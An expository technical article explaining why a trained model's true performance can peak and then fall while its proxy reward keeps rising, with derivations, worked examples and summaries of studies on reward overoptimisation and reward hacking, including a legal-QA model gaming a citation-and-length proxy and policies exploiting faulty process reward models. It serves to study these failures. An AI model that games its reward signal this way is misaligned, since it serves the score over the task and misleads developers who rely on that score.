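# Why a model can unlearn its true goal while its proxy loss keeps falling

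## What it means for a model to unlearn its true goal

Machine-learning developers can rarely train a model directly on the true objective, meaning what they want from the model. Instead, they train it on a proxy, which is something similar that they can measure. For example, a company that wants helpful answers cannot measure helpfulness directly, so it might train on a score that predicts which of two answers a human rater would prefer. Because the proxy resembles the true objective, training on it usually improves both at first. Later, the proxy can keep improving while performance on the true objective falls, sometimes below its level at the start of training.

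As optimisation continues, the proxy score keeps rising, while the true score rises, peaks and then falls. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an early measurement of this with human judges. It trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned predictor of human preferences as the proxy. Labellers preferred the new summaries to the earlier ones under light optimisation, but the summaries got worse as optimisation increased, and eventually the predictor's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

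A model unlearns its true goal when its true score rises to a peak and then falls in absolute terms while the proxy still improves. This is unrelated to "machine unlearning", the deliberate deletion of data from a trained model.

### Loss, reward and distance

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on its training data. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. A reward is a loss with the sign reversed, so a falling proxy loss is the same thing as a rising proxy reward.

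If the steps are infinitely small, the proxy cannot get worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the equation for the expected reward J, whose rate of change equals the squared length of its gradient, dJ/dt = ‖∇J‖² ≥ 0. Real training takes finite, noisy steps, so the proxy can sometimes get worse in practice. The true objective does not appear in the equation, so this guarantee does not cover it.

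In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scorer gives it a reward, and an update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The base policy is the one that training starts from. The scorer may be a program, such as one that runs tests on code, or a reward model, which is itself trained. In the Reddit work, labellers saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The reward model r was then trained to minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss is small when the preferred summary scores well above the other. After training on some tens of thousands of these choices, the reward model scores the policy's outputs in place of human judges.

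Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the formula KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the trained policy and Q is the base policy. It is zero when the two behave identically and large when the trained policy often produces outputs that the base policy would hardly ever produce. Researchers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its start, and they often plot KL on the horizontal axis to measure how much optimisation has taken place. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so KL is a poor way to compare optimisation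 across methods.

### An absolute fall after a rise

A more exact definition needs three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from early, middle and late training. The proxy score rises from each checkpoint to the next, while the true score rises from early to middle and then falls. If the late model's true score is below the early model's, the training between them has done harm overall.

The stretch after the peak is overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as a regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the same test, checking whether the proxy rises while independently assessed performance falls, but warns that it misses some reward hacking, since an exploit can be present from the outset or can raise the proxy without changing quality. Neither definition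 requires true performance to have risen earlier, but unlearning does, because the model must first have learned the goal.

To count as unlearning, performance on the true goal must therefore improve before it falls. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This meets the test for overoptimisation, but we would also need to know that accuracy had improved beforehand to call it unlearning.

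A widening gap between proxy and true score is a weaker finding than a fall in the true score, though researchers sometimes give both the same name. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) studies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that grades each output against others for the same prompt. It treats a run as reward hacking when progress on held-out reward lags behind progress on training reward, which happened throughout training for two of its models, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. A held-out score can lag in this way and still rise until the last step.

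A plateau in the true goal is different from unlearning it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the proxy as the goal plus an error and study how the goal changes as one selects for higher proxy values. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises and then stays constant, so further optimisation neither helps nor harms it. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law and keep "strong" for cases where more optimisation does damage.

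Papers define the labels differently. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "strong" only for a goal that ends at its minimum, and "weak" for any goal that stays below some ceiling short of its maximum. Under these definitions, a model whose accuracy peaked at 80% and then fell to 60% would count as weak, although it has unlearned something.

Some models exploit the proxy without ever learning the true goal, so they have nothing to unlearn. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained language models against process reward models, which score the individual steps of a piece of reasoning. With one such scorer, Skywork-1.5B, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while the share of correct answers stayed near zero.

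Forgetting after a change of training data can look much more like unlearning. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model follows written directions through city streets. Training used absolute directions such as north and east, and the test used left and right. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, cut per-step accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 1.3%. The examples were correct for their task but never exercised the other skill, and the model lost it. (Reinforcement learning on the same task raised the figure to 91.8%.) In unlearning, the task and the scorer stay the same throughout, and the model gets worse at the task it is being trained on. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own training samples and the data change as the policy does, although the prompts and the scorer stay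 fixed.

### Goodhart's law and its strong version

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein reads this as a claim that the goal eventually stops improving. In 2022 he named a "strong version" of the law, which adds that, with effective enough optimisation, the goal gets worse, and often much worse than if nobody had optimised at all.

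He explains the curve by saying that training uses up the useful resemblance between the proxy and the goal. Early on, the two are similar enough that progress on one is also progress on the other. As optimisation continues, less of that resemblance is left to exploit, until further progress on the proxy no longer helps the goal. In his example, a researcher wants an image classifier to label new images accurately, but the proxy differs from this goal in both objective and data. The researcher trains on a smooth loss, because accuracy has no useful gradient, and uses the training set instead of new images.

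Lambert separates unlearning from overfitting. In overfitting, he writes, training accuracy improves while held-out accuracy degrades, but both measure the same task on different data; in overoptimisation the metric itself was never quite right. Sohl-Dickstein treats the finite training set as another imperfect proxy, so his account covers both. He also uses "overfitting" more narrowly than Lambert, to mean that the proxy improves more than the goal, and treats an absolute decline in the goal as a further event. His wider view of the proxy is more useful for explaining the curve, since a model that fits wrong labels in its training set can lose a correct rule in much the same way as a policy that exploits a faulty reward model. Lambert's distinction still matters in practice, because fresh examples scored by the same faulty metric will expose overfitting but may miss overoptimisation entirely.

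Performance on the true goal stops improving once training has exhausted the proxy's resemblance to it, but this does not explain why performance then falls. Sohl-Dickstein is explicit that a popular explanation, the optimiser's curse, does not explain the fall either. The curse is the statistical fact that the option with the highest noisy estimate tends to be overestimated. This explains why the gap between proxy and goal grows, but not why performance on the goal gets worse in absolute terms.

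Gao and colleagues model the proxy as the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Among outputs with a given proxy score, the expected true reward then rises linearly with that score, with slope Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). If X and Z have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of expected true reward. The gap between proxy and true reward grows without limit, but the slope is always positive, so in this model more optimisation always helps. True reward fell in their experiments, so something the model leaves out must have caused the drop. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* reaches a similar conclusion, that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimising an almost-correct objective does worse than not optimising.

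However, the argument depends on well-behaved noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried independent errors with a power-law distribution, under which enormous errors are rare but not negligible. The expected goal rose, then dropped sharply to its level without any optimisation. Moderately high proxy scores still pick out good options, but extremely high ones come almost entirely from huge errors. Because these errors are unrelated to the goal, choosing by them is no better than choosing at random. Independent noise can therefore produce an absolute fall in the goal, though in this example only back to the starting level. When they instead let the error depend on the goal, with the largest errors attached to the worst options, the expected goal fell without bound. Their model describes selection among fixed options, so applying it to a network under gradient descent takes further argument.

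An imperfect proxy also doesn't always produce the same curve in true reward. In Wahi's simplest counterexample, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, so every score is wrong but the ranking is perfect and optimisation does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a rise and then a decline in true reward inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. Summarising the same analysis, Wahi lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery as further possibilities under stated conditions.

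### What an experiment has to measure

Researchers cannot detect unlearning from the proxy curve alone, so an experiment needs a true score that is not used in training. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this limit for verifiers, which are programs that accept or reject answers. Suppose the same verifier accepts only correct answers in one world but accepts some wrong answers in another. The rewards are identical in both worlds, so training proceeds identically and the complete logs have the same distribution. No monitor that uses only those logs can distinguish the two worlds.

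Human judges can provide the outside score, but they are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced them with a gold reward model, a large fixed model that labels pairs of outputs. Smaller proxy reward models learn from those labels, and the policy trains on a proxy. The gold model also scores the policy during training, but the policy is not trained on those scores. The gold score rose and then fell, in a pattern regular enough for Gao and colleagues to fit curves to it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of at most 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Gold models make frequent measurement cheap, but the "true" score then measures agreement with another model.

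Frequent measurement matters because comparing only the first and last checkpoints hides the peak. If accuracy rose from 50% to 70% and then fell back to 50%, those two checkpoints would show no change. Moya and colleagues therefore look for any two points in a run where the later one has higher verifier reward but lower correctness. Each point on the Reddit summary curve is a separate policy with its own KL penalty, so the curve shows that heavier optimisation gave worse summaries, but it doesn't follow any single model over the peak. Small evaluations can also be unreliable. Verma mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

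Whether the true score falls can also depend on which true score a study uses. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on a proxy that rewarded legal citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions dropped from 50.0%, which is chance, to 7.2%. But a second true score, which gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed roughly flat near zero throughout training. The model had mostly stopped answering, with the share of responses that had a properly formatted answer falling from 90.0% to 10.9%. Following Wahi's advice to state what the independent score measures would greatly affect how one reads this run.

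### Behaviour and inner goals

"Goal" here refers to measured behaviour. A model has unlearned its true goal when its outputs serve that goal less well than they did before. The curve doesn't show what, if anything, changed inside the model, because best-of-n sampling produces the same rise and fall in output quality without changing any parameters.

The legal model shows that behaviour can be a misleading guide to ability. Its proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than would fit in the 256 tokens (word fragments) allowed per response. Responses grew until they reached the limit, and the answer line, which the prompt put last, was often missing. On the roughly 35 questions it did answer, the trained model was right 65.7% of the time, against 55.6% before training. Sahoo and Shenk treat that as weak evidence of intact ability, since on a smaller set the model got only one of its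 five answers right. They cannot yet tell whether it had learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of tokens, and they propose running it again with a longer limit to find out.

A declining score on the training task cannot establish claims about a model's inner goals. One such claim is goal misgeneralisation, which means that a model trained on a correct signal competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Evidence would have to come from how the model behaves in situations where different goals lead to different actions, from its internal workings, or from how readily the old behaviour returns.

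## The condition under which the true objective starts to fall

Whether the true objective rises or falls at any point in training depends on how it relates to the proxy at that point. How well the two agree at the start determines only whether the true objective rises or falls at first. Both facts follow from short calculations, one for gradient descent and one for a policy trained with a KL penalty.

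### Gradient descent on the proxy

Let L_P be the proxy loss and L_T the true loss. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction −∇L_P, and the chain rule gives the effect on the true loss:

dL_T/dt = −⟨∇L_T, ∇L_P⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds the results. It is positive when the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees, and negative beyond that. The true loss therefore falls while the angle is less than 90 degrees and starts to rise once the angle exceeds 90 degrees.

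Even in a model with two parameters, the true loss can start to rise while the proxy loss keeps falling. Suppose the true loss is half the squared distance from (3, 1), the proxy loss is half the squared distance from (4, 0), and training starts at (0, 0). Gradient descent on the proxy moves in a straight line to (4, 0), and the proxy loss falls from 8 to 0. The true loss falls from 5 to 0.5 at (3, 0), where the gradients of the two losses are at right angles, and then rises to 1. Training therefore lowers the true loss overall, but part of the improvement is lost after (3, 0).

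If the true optimum is instead at (5, 1), the same distance from the proxy's optimum as before, the true loss falls from 13 to 1 and never rises, because training stops before it reaches the turning point. Whether the true objective starts to fall therefore depends on the direction of the proxy's error and the starting point, as well as on the size of the error.

Real training differs from this analysis in two ways. Steps have finite length, so a step that is too long can raise the true loss even when the gradients agree. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each entry of the gradient, so the relevant inner product is between the true gradient and the step the optimiser actually takes.

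### The covariance under the current policy

In reinforcement learning it is easier to follow the probabilities of outputs than the parameters behind them. Write r(y) for the true reward of an output y, s(y) for its proxy score, and π₀(y) for its probability under the base policy. Consider the family of policies

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(β s(y)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 this is the base policy, and a larger β shifts more probability towards outputs with high proxy scores. The family matters because it solves the standard training problem exactly. As Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, recall, π_β is the policy that maximises expected proxy reward minus a KL penalty of weight 1/β. Weakening the penalty is the same as raising β.

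To see how the true reward responds, take the logarithm of π_β(y) and differentiate it in β. The result is s(y) − E_β[s], where E_β means the average under π_β. So an output gains probability when its proxy score is above the current average, and loses probability when its score is below. Weighting each output by its true reward and adding up gives

d E_β[r] / dβ = Cov_β(r, s).

The covariance is positive when outputs with above-average proxy scores tend to have above-average true reward. Replacing r with s turns the right-hand side into the variance of the proxy score, which is never negative, so the mean proxy score never falls. The mean true reward, however, starts to fall when its covariance with the proxy score turns negative.

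The subscript β matters because it means the covariance is taken under the current policy, which may produce outputs that the base policy hardly ever produced. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states the same identity for a slightly different case, where optimisation changes the mix of situations that a fixed decision rule is applied to. If the score being optimised has a positive covariance with the proxy value and a zero or negative covariance with the true value, the proxy improves while the true value stalls or falls.

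The identity is exact for an ideal optimiser but only a guide to an actual training run. Natural policy gradient is an idealised method that measures each step by how much it changes the output probabilities. If every output has its own parameter, it follows this family exactly, with β as training time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested three standard training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) on a summarisation task and a safety task. All three achieved substantially less reward than π_β at the same KL divergence, while best-of-n sampling came close to it.

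### An example with three behaviours

Suppose a model can respond to a task in three ways. Under the base policy, it fails with probability 0.60, solves the task with probability 0.39, and takes a shortcut with probability 0.01. Failing earns 0 on both the proxy and the true reward, and solving the task earns 1 on both. The shortcut earns a proxy score of 2 because the scorer is faulty, but its true reward is 0. The proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.92 under the base policy, so a developer who checked the proxy on samples from this model would probably be satisfied with it.

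| β | Fail | Solve (true score) | Shortcut | Mean proxy | Correlation of proxy and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2.05 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1.28 | −0.66 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.79 | −0.97 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | −1.00 |

The true score rises from 0.39 to 0.72 and then falls almost to zero, while the mean proxy climbs throughout. The scorer does not change. Since the true reward is 1 for solving and 0 otherwise, its covariance with the proxy simplifies to the probability of solving times (1 − mean proxy). The probability of solving therefore rises while the mean proxy is below 1, the proxy score for solving, and falls once the mean exceeds 1. At first, most of the alternatives are failures, which score lower than solving. As failures disappear,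 the main alternative becomes the shortcut, which scores higher.

The true score peaks at β = ½ ln 60 ≈ 2.05, where failing and taking the shortcut are equally likely. It falls back to its starting value of 0.39 at β = ln 60 ≈ 4.09 and stays below that value for larger β.

Making the shortcut a hundred times rarer only about doubles the amount of optimisation possible before the true score starts to fall. If the shortcut's base probability were 0.0001, with the difference added to the probability of failing, the correlation under the base policy would be 0.999 and the true score would peak at 0.96, at β ≈ 4.36. With further optimisation, the true score would still fall to zero. It stays high only if the base policy never takes the shortcut.

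In principle the fall is predictable before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the total change in true reward, from the base policy to π_β, equals a covariance under the base policy:

E_β[r] − E₀[r] = Cov₀(r, exp(βs) / E₀[exp(βs)]).

This is compatible with the earlier identity because the proxy now appears inside an exponential, which gives enormous weight to the highest scores. At β = 5 the weight is 79 for the shortcut and 0.53 for solving, and the covariance is −0.18, which is the drop from 0.39 to 0.21. A developer with true scores for a sample of base-model outputs could estimate this covariance without training anything, but only if the sample contains the shortcut. A sample of 100 outputs would contain no examples of a 1% behaviour about 37% of the time, and the estimate would then show steady improvement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that their estimator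 converges slowly when the KL penalty is small, which is when a fall is most likely.

### Correlated proxies

The example separates two things that people ask of a proxy, that it look sensible on ordinary behaviour and that it remain safe to optimise. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on that separation. They consider an agent that takes actions in a series of states, and call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In symbols,

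E₀[ ((s − E₀[s]) / σ_s) × ((R − E₀[R]) / σ_R) ] = r,

where R is the true reward, s the proxy, σ_s and σ_R their standard deviations, and E₀ the average over what the base policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

The definition requires a positive correlation to exclude proxies that nobody would have chosen. Optimising the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, for example, but few people would call the negative a good measure that optimisation then corrupted. The definition uses the base policy as a threshold because a developer whose trained model does worse than the base policy would have been better off not training it. It also allows the proxy and the true reward to disagree by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely visits. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, an earlier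 definition by Skalse and colleagues counted a proxy as "unhackable" only if it matched the true reward up to scaling.

They checked the definition in four realistic environments and a small gridworld. In a traffic simulator, the true reward was the negative of total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated under a base policy modelled on human driving. A policy trained on the proxy alone made autonomous cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars stuck behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Median true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In a diabetes care simulator, where the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin, it fell from −72,600 to −599,000. The same pattern held for pandemic policy, for a language model scored by a larger reward model, and for the gridworld.

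These comparisons cover only the base and final policies, so they do not show whether the true reward rose first. The covariance identity suggests that it often would. For a model that gives a single response to a single prompt, the true reward rises at the start of optimisation if and only if it is positively correlated with the proxy under the base policy. This condition does not determine what happens later in optimisation.

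The threshold also differs from the one for unlearning. In the three-behaviour example, the true score is already falling at β = 3, where it is 0.63, still well above 0.39. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this is not reward hacking until β passes 4.09. A study that uses their definition can therefore miss a long stretch in which further training does harm.

A proxy can correlate strongly with true reward across many prompts even if it scores the worse answers to each prompt higher. This can happen because some prompts are easy, and a model tends to score well on them by any measure. Since training raises or lowers the probability of answers within each prompt, the covariance within prompts determines whether true reward rises. A similar problem can arise in tasks with many steps. In the diabetes simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step was a small change in behaviour,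 but over time it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range, into states that the base policy seldom reached.

### Which errors are enough

Write the proxy as the true reward plus an error, s = r + e. The covariance then splits into two parts:

Cov_β(r, s) = Var_β(r) + Cov_β(r, e).

The variance is never negative, so it can only push the true reward up. The true reward falls when its covariance with the error is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance. In the three-behaviour example, the error is 2 for the shortcut and 0 otherwise. Under the base policy, the covariance is −0.008 and the variance is 0.24, so the true reward rises at first. By β = 3, the covariance is −0.41 and the variance is 0.23, so the true reward is falling.

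Some errors never make the true reward fall. A constant offset, as in the counterexample from Wahi, is one example, because it has zero covariance with the true reward. Another is an error that is statistically independent of the true reward under the base policy, as long as Z(β) is finite. The factor exp(βs) then splits into exp(βr) × exp(βe), so the error and the true reward remain independent as β grows, and their covariance stays at zero. The true reward therefore rises exactly as fast in β as it would if the developers had optimised it directly, but the policy moves further from the base policy to achieve the same gain.

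This fits the model of Gao and colleagues, in which independent normal noise slows the rise in true reward without reversing it. Their formula also holds approximately for independent noise of any shape within a narrow range, as long as the true reward is normally distributed. They expected the fall in true reward in their experiments to come mainly from optimisation pushing outputs away from the data the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

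Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a closed form for the damage. It compares the policy trained on the proxy with a policy trained on the true reward under the same KL penalty, and expresses the difference in their true reward as

Cov₀( r, (exp(βr) / E₀[exp(βr)]) × (1 − exp(βe) / E*[exp(βe)]) ),

where E* is the average under the policy trained on the true reward. If the error is constant, the last bracket is zero and so is the damage. If the error is independent of the true reward, the covariance again comes to zero. The formula assumes that both policies solve the KL-penalised problem exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test it in a reward-hacking experiment of their own.

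They describe the difference as growing exponentially with the size of the error and with β. The weights inside the formula do grow this way, but the difference itself cannot exceed the range of the true reward. In the three-behaviour example, it rises from 0.02 at β = 1 to 0.30 at β = 3, 0.78 at β = 5 and 0.99 at β = 8, where it levels off. It is already 0.12 when the true score peaks. A model can do worse than it would have with perfect feedback long before its true score begins to drop, so a positive difference is not evidence of unlearning.

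### Heavy-tailed errors

The argument about independent errors requires Z(β) to be finite. This condition fails when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty gives little protection in that case. The paper proves that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, there are policies with an arbitrarily high mean score and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

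When proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its mean score with little KL divergence by very rarely producing outputs that score extremely high. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Moving a thousandth of the probability onto outputs that score above 1,000 raises the mean by at least 1 and adds about 0.013 nats of KL divergence (nats are the unit when using natural logarithms). Moving a millionth onto outputs that score above a million raises the mean by at least as much and adds about 0.00003 nats. If the chance of a score above t were instead exp(−t), both moves would add about 1 nat. With heavy tails, more extreme outputs therefore give the same increase in proxy reward with less KL divergence.

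This theorem does not require the error to be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues extend it to language models, using the fact that a response's reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that stays this close to the base policy can gain almost no true reward, however high its proxy score. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds them depends on the algorithm. The result also concerns true reward that fails to rise, rather than true reward that rises and then falls.

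Independent errors can make the true reward rise and then fall only under a different method of optimisation. In this method, a selector keeps only the options whose proxy score exceeds a cut-off, and gradually raises the cut-off. The expected true reward falls whenever the options at the cut-off have a higher average true reward than those above it, because the selector discards the options at the cut-off next. The following results all concern this kind of selection, and all but the last assume that the error is independent of the true reward.

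| Source | True reward | Error | Expected true reward as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Finite mean, no upper limit | Tail thinner than any exponential | Grows without limit |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law with finite variance | Rises, then falls back to its starting level |
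| Kwa and colleagues | Finite mean, tail much thinner than the error's | Subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed) | Ends at its starting level |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Unbounded below | Power law, with a heavier tail for worse options | Can fall without limit |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law by the correlation between the proxy and the goal within the top fraction of options by proxy score. The correlation is near zero in the weak form and negative in the strong form. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation stays positive and approaches zero very slowly as that fraction shrinks, so in practice the proxy remains useful for a long time.

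The correlation can turn negative even when the error has nothing to do with the goal. An option with a low true value needs a larger error to clear the cut-off. With an exponential error, the expected overshoot beyond the cut-off is the same however large the required error is. With a power law, the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the required error, so the worst options that clear the cut-off tend to clear it by the widest margin, and selection then favors them.

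The relative thickness of the tails also matters. When the goal and the error both follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between the goal and the proxy among top options approaches 1 if the error has the thinner tail, and becomes negative if the error's tail is sufficiently thicker than the goal's. The expected goal can also start to fall only under very strong selection. In one of their calculations, where the error was small compared with the goal, this happened only when the selector kept about one option in four million.

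To look for heavy-tailed errors in real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open models, a small one based on Pythia-1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model with Starling. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for inputs that Starling would score very highly. A policy that used the best input found 1% of the time would have had more than 13 nats of KL divergence and gained less than 0.03 in reward, whereas the theorem describes large gains in reward for little divergence. However, the search could cover only a minute share of possible texts, and they measured the tails of the reward, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of the error.

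If reward models do have light-tailed errors, then heavy tails cannot explain why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because the error and the true reward are dependent, since outputs that a reward model badly overrates may have features that make them bad. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, and it agrees with the covariance identity, under which a light-tailed error can lower the true reward only if the two are negatively related. Kwa and colleagues also mention the alternative that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments had heavier tails than the open ones.

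### The shapes the curve can take

A rise followed by a fall is one of several possible curves for the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* classifies these curves for methods that sample several outputs and choose among them by proxy score. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the base policy's outputs. Best-of-n sampling then selects percentile u with density n uⁿ⁻¹. If we treat n as continuous, the rate of change of the expected true reward is the covariance of the true reward with log u. This is the earlier identity with n in place of β and log u in place of the proxy score. Soft best-of-n picks among the n samples at random but favours high scores, and its expected true reward peaks where the covariance of the true reward with u is zero.

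Switching the optimiser from scores to percentiles can greatly change the curve that the true reward follows, even with the same model and a very similar scorer. In the three-behaviour example, best-of-n returns a solution when at least one of the n samples solves the task and none takes the shortcut, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.60ⁿ. This peaks at 0.91 for n = 8, compared with a peak of 0.72 for π_β, and drops to 0.37 at n = 100. If the scorer gave the shortcut 20 points instead of 2, best-of-n would behave the same because the ranking would not change, but the true score under π_β would peak at only 0.40, at β ≈ 0.06.

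The central theorem of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* is that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and that stronger optimisation shifts probability towards higher proxy scores in a strict and regular way, as it does for best-of-n and π_β. The expected true reward can then follow one of four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall (reward hacking), a fall and then a rise (which the paper calls reward grokking), or decline from the start.

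These assumptions are not quite enough. The example can be extended with a fourth behaviour, an outstanding solution with a base probability of one in a million, a proxy score of 3 and a true reward of 1. Under π_β the true score now rises to 0.72, falls to about 0.11 near β = 6.5, and climbs again to 0.94 by β = 12. It has two turning points, although the true reward is bounded and the policy is of the required kind. The proof relies on the number of sign changes in a function assumed to be fixed, but this function changes with the strength of optimisation. For best-of-n and π_β, the conclusion holds if the average true reward at each proxy score changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. The original three behaviours meet this condition, but adding the fourth violates it.

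The paper also offers a rule for telling the shapes apart, based on whether the true reward slopes up or down at the bottom and at the top of the proxy scale. If true reward slopes down at the top, enough optimisation will eventually lower it, because heavy optimisation concentrates on the highest scores. The slope at the bottom can be misleading. Suppose true reward climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of proxy scores and then declines steadily to 0 at the top. The rule predicts a rise and then a fall, but the expected true reward falls immediately, from 0.50 with one sample to 0.37 with two. The covariance under the base policy correctly predicts this fall because it accounts for the whole range of outputs.

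The accompanying experiments show that the true reward can fall even when the proxy is wrong about only a small share of responses. In one, the proxy equalled the true reward for most of 60,000 responses to a single prompt and moved in the opposite direction only among the top-scoring ones. The true reward under best-of-n first rose and then fell, even when the disagreement affected only the top 5%. The researchers built this disagreement in by hand, so the experiment shows the effect of such an error but not whether real reward models have it. In a second experiment, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one. Some runs produced the same rise and fall. Where the proxy moved opposite to the true reward throughout, the best choice was to leave the base policy unchanged.

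El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated the expected goal for a uniform goal with an independent log-normal error, and found that it rose, fell, and then rose again above its first peak. They could not prove this, and they warn that the calculation may be numerically unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors. If the pattern is real, even a clear fall in the true score would not prove that further optimisation must make things worse.

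## How limits and trade-offs turn improvement into decline

The covariance between the proxy and the true reward can turn negative during training even though neither reward function has changed. One explanation is that some behaviours raise both rewards, but once the model does them 100% of the time, it cannot improve further that way. The remaining ways to raise the proxy may all lower the true reward.

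### Running into a boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, express this idea as geometry. They study Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. For each policy they record how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. This list of frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure:

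η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here s is a state, a is an action, t counts the steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that state and action.

Expected reward is therefore linear in the frequencies, so the direction that raises it fastest is the same everywhere. The achievable frequencies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. The angle between the gradients is constant here, unlike in the earlier example with two quadratic losses, where it changed during training. Only the boundary of the polytope can therefore make the true reward start to fall.

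A two-variable example shows how this happens. Suppose a model receives hard problems and personal questions equally often. Let x be the fraction of problems on which it checks its work, and y the fraction of questions on which it flatters the user. Raters like both, so the proxy is 2x + y, but the true reward is 2x − y. Before training, x and y are both 0.5, so the proxy is 1.5 and the true reward is 0.5.

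Steepest ascent on the proxy moves in the direction (2, 1), so checking increases twice as fast as flattery. At (1, 0.75) the proxy is 2.75 and the true reward has risen to 1.25. The model now always checks its work, so x cannot increase further. The path then follows the edge of the square to (1, 1), where the proxy reaches 3 and the true reward falls to 1. Flattery increased along the whole path, but the gains from checking outweighed its harm until checking reached its limit.

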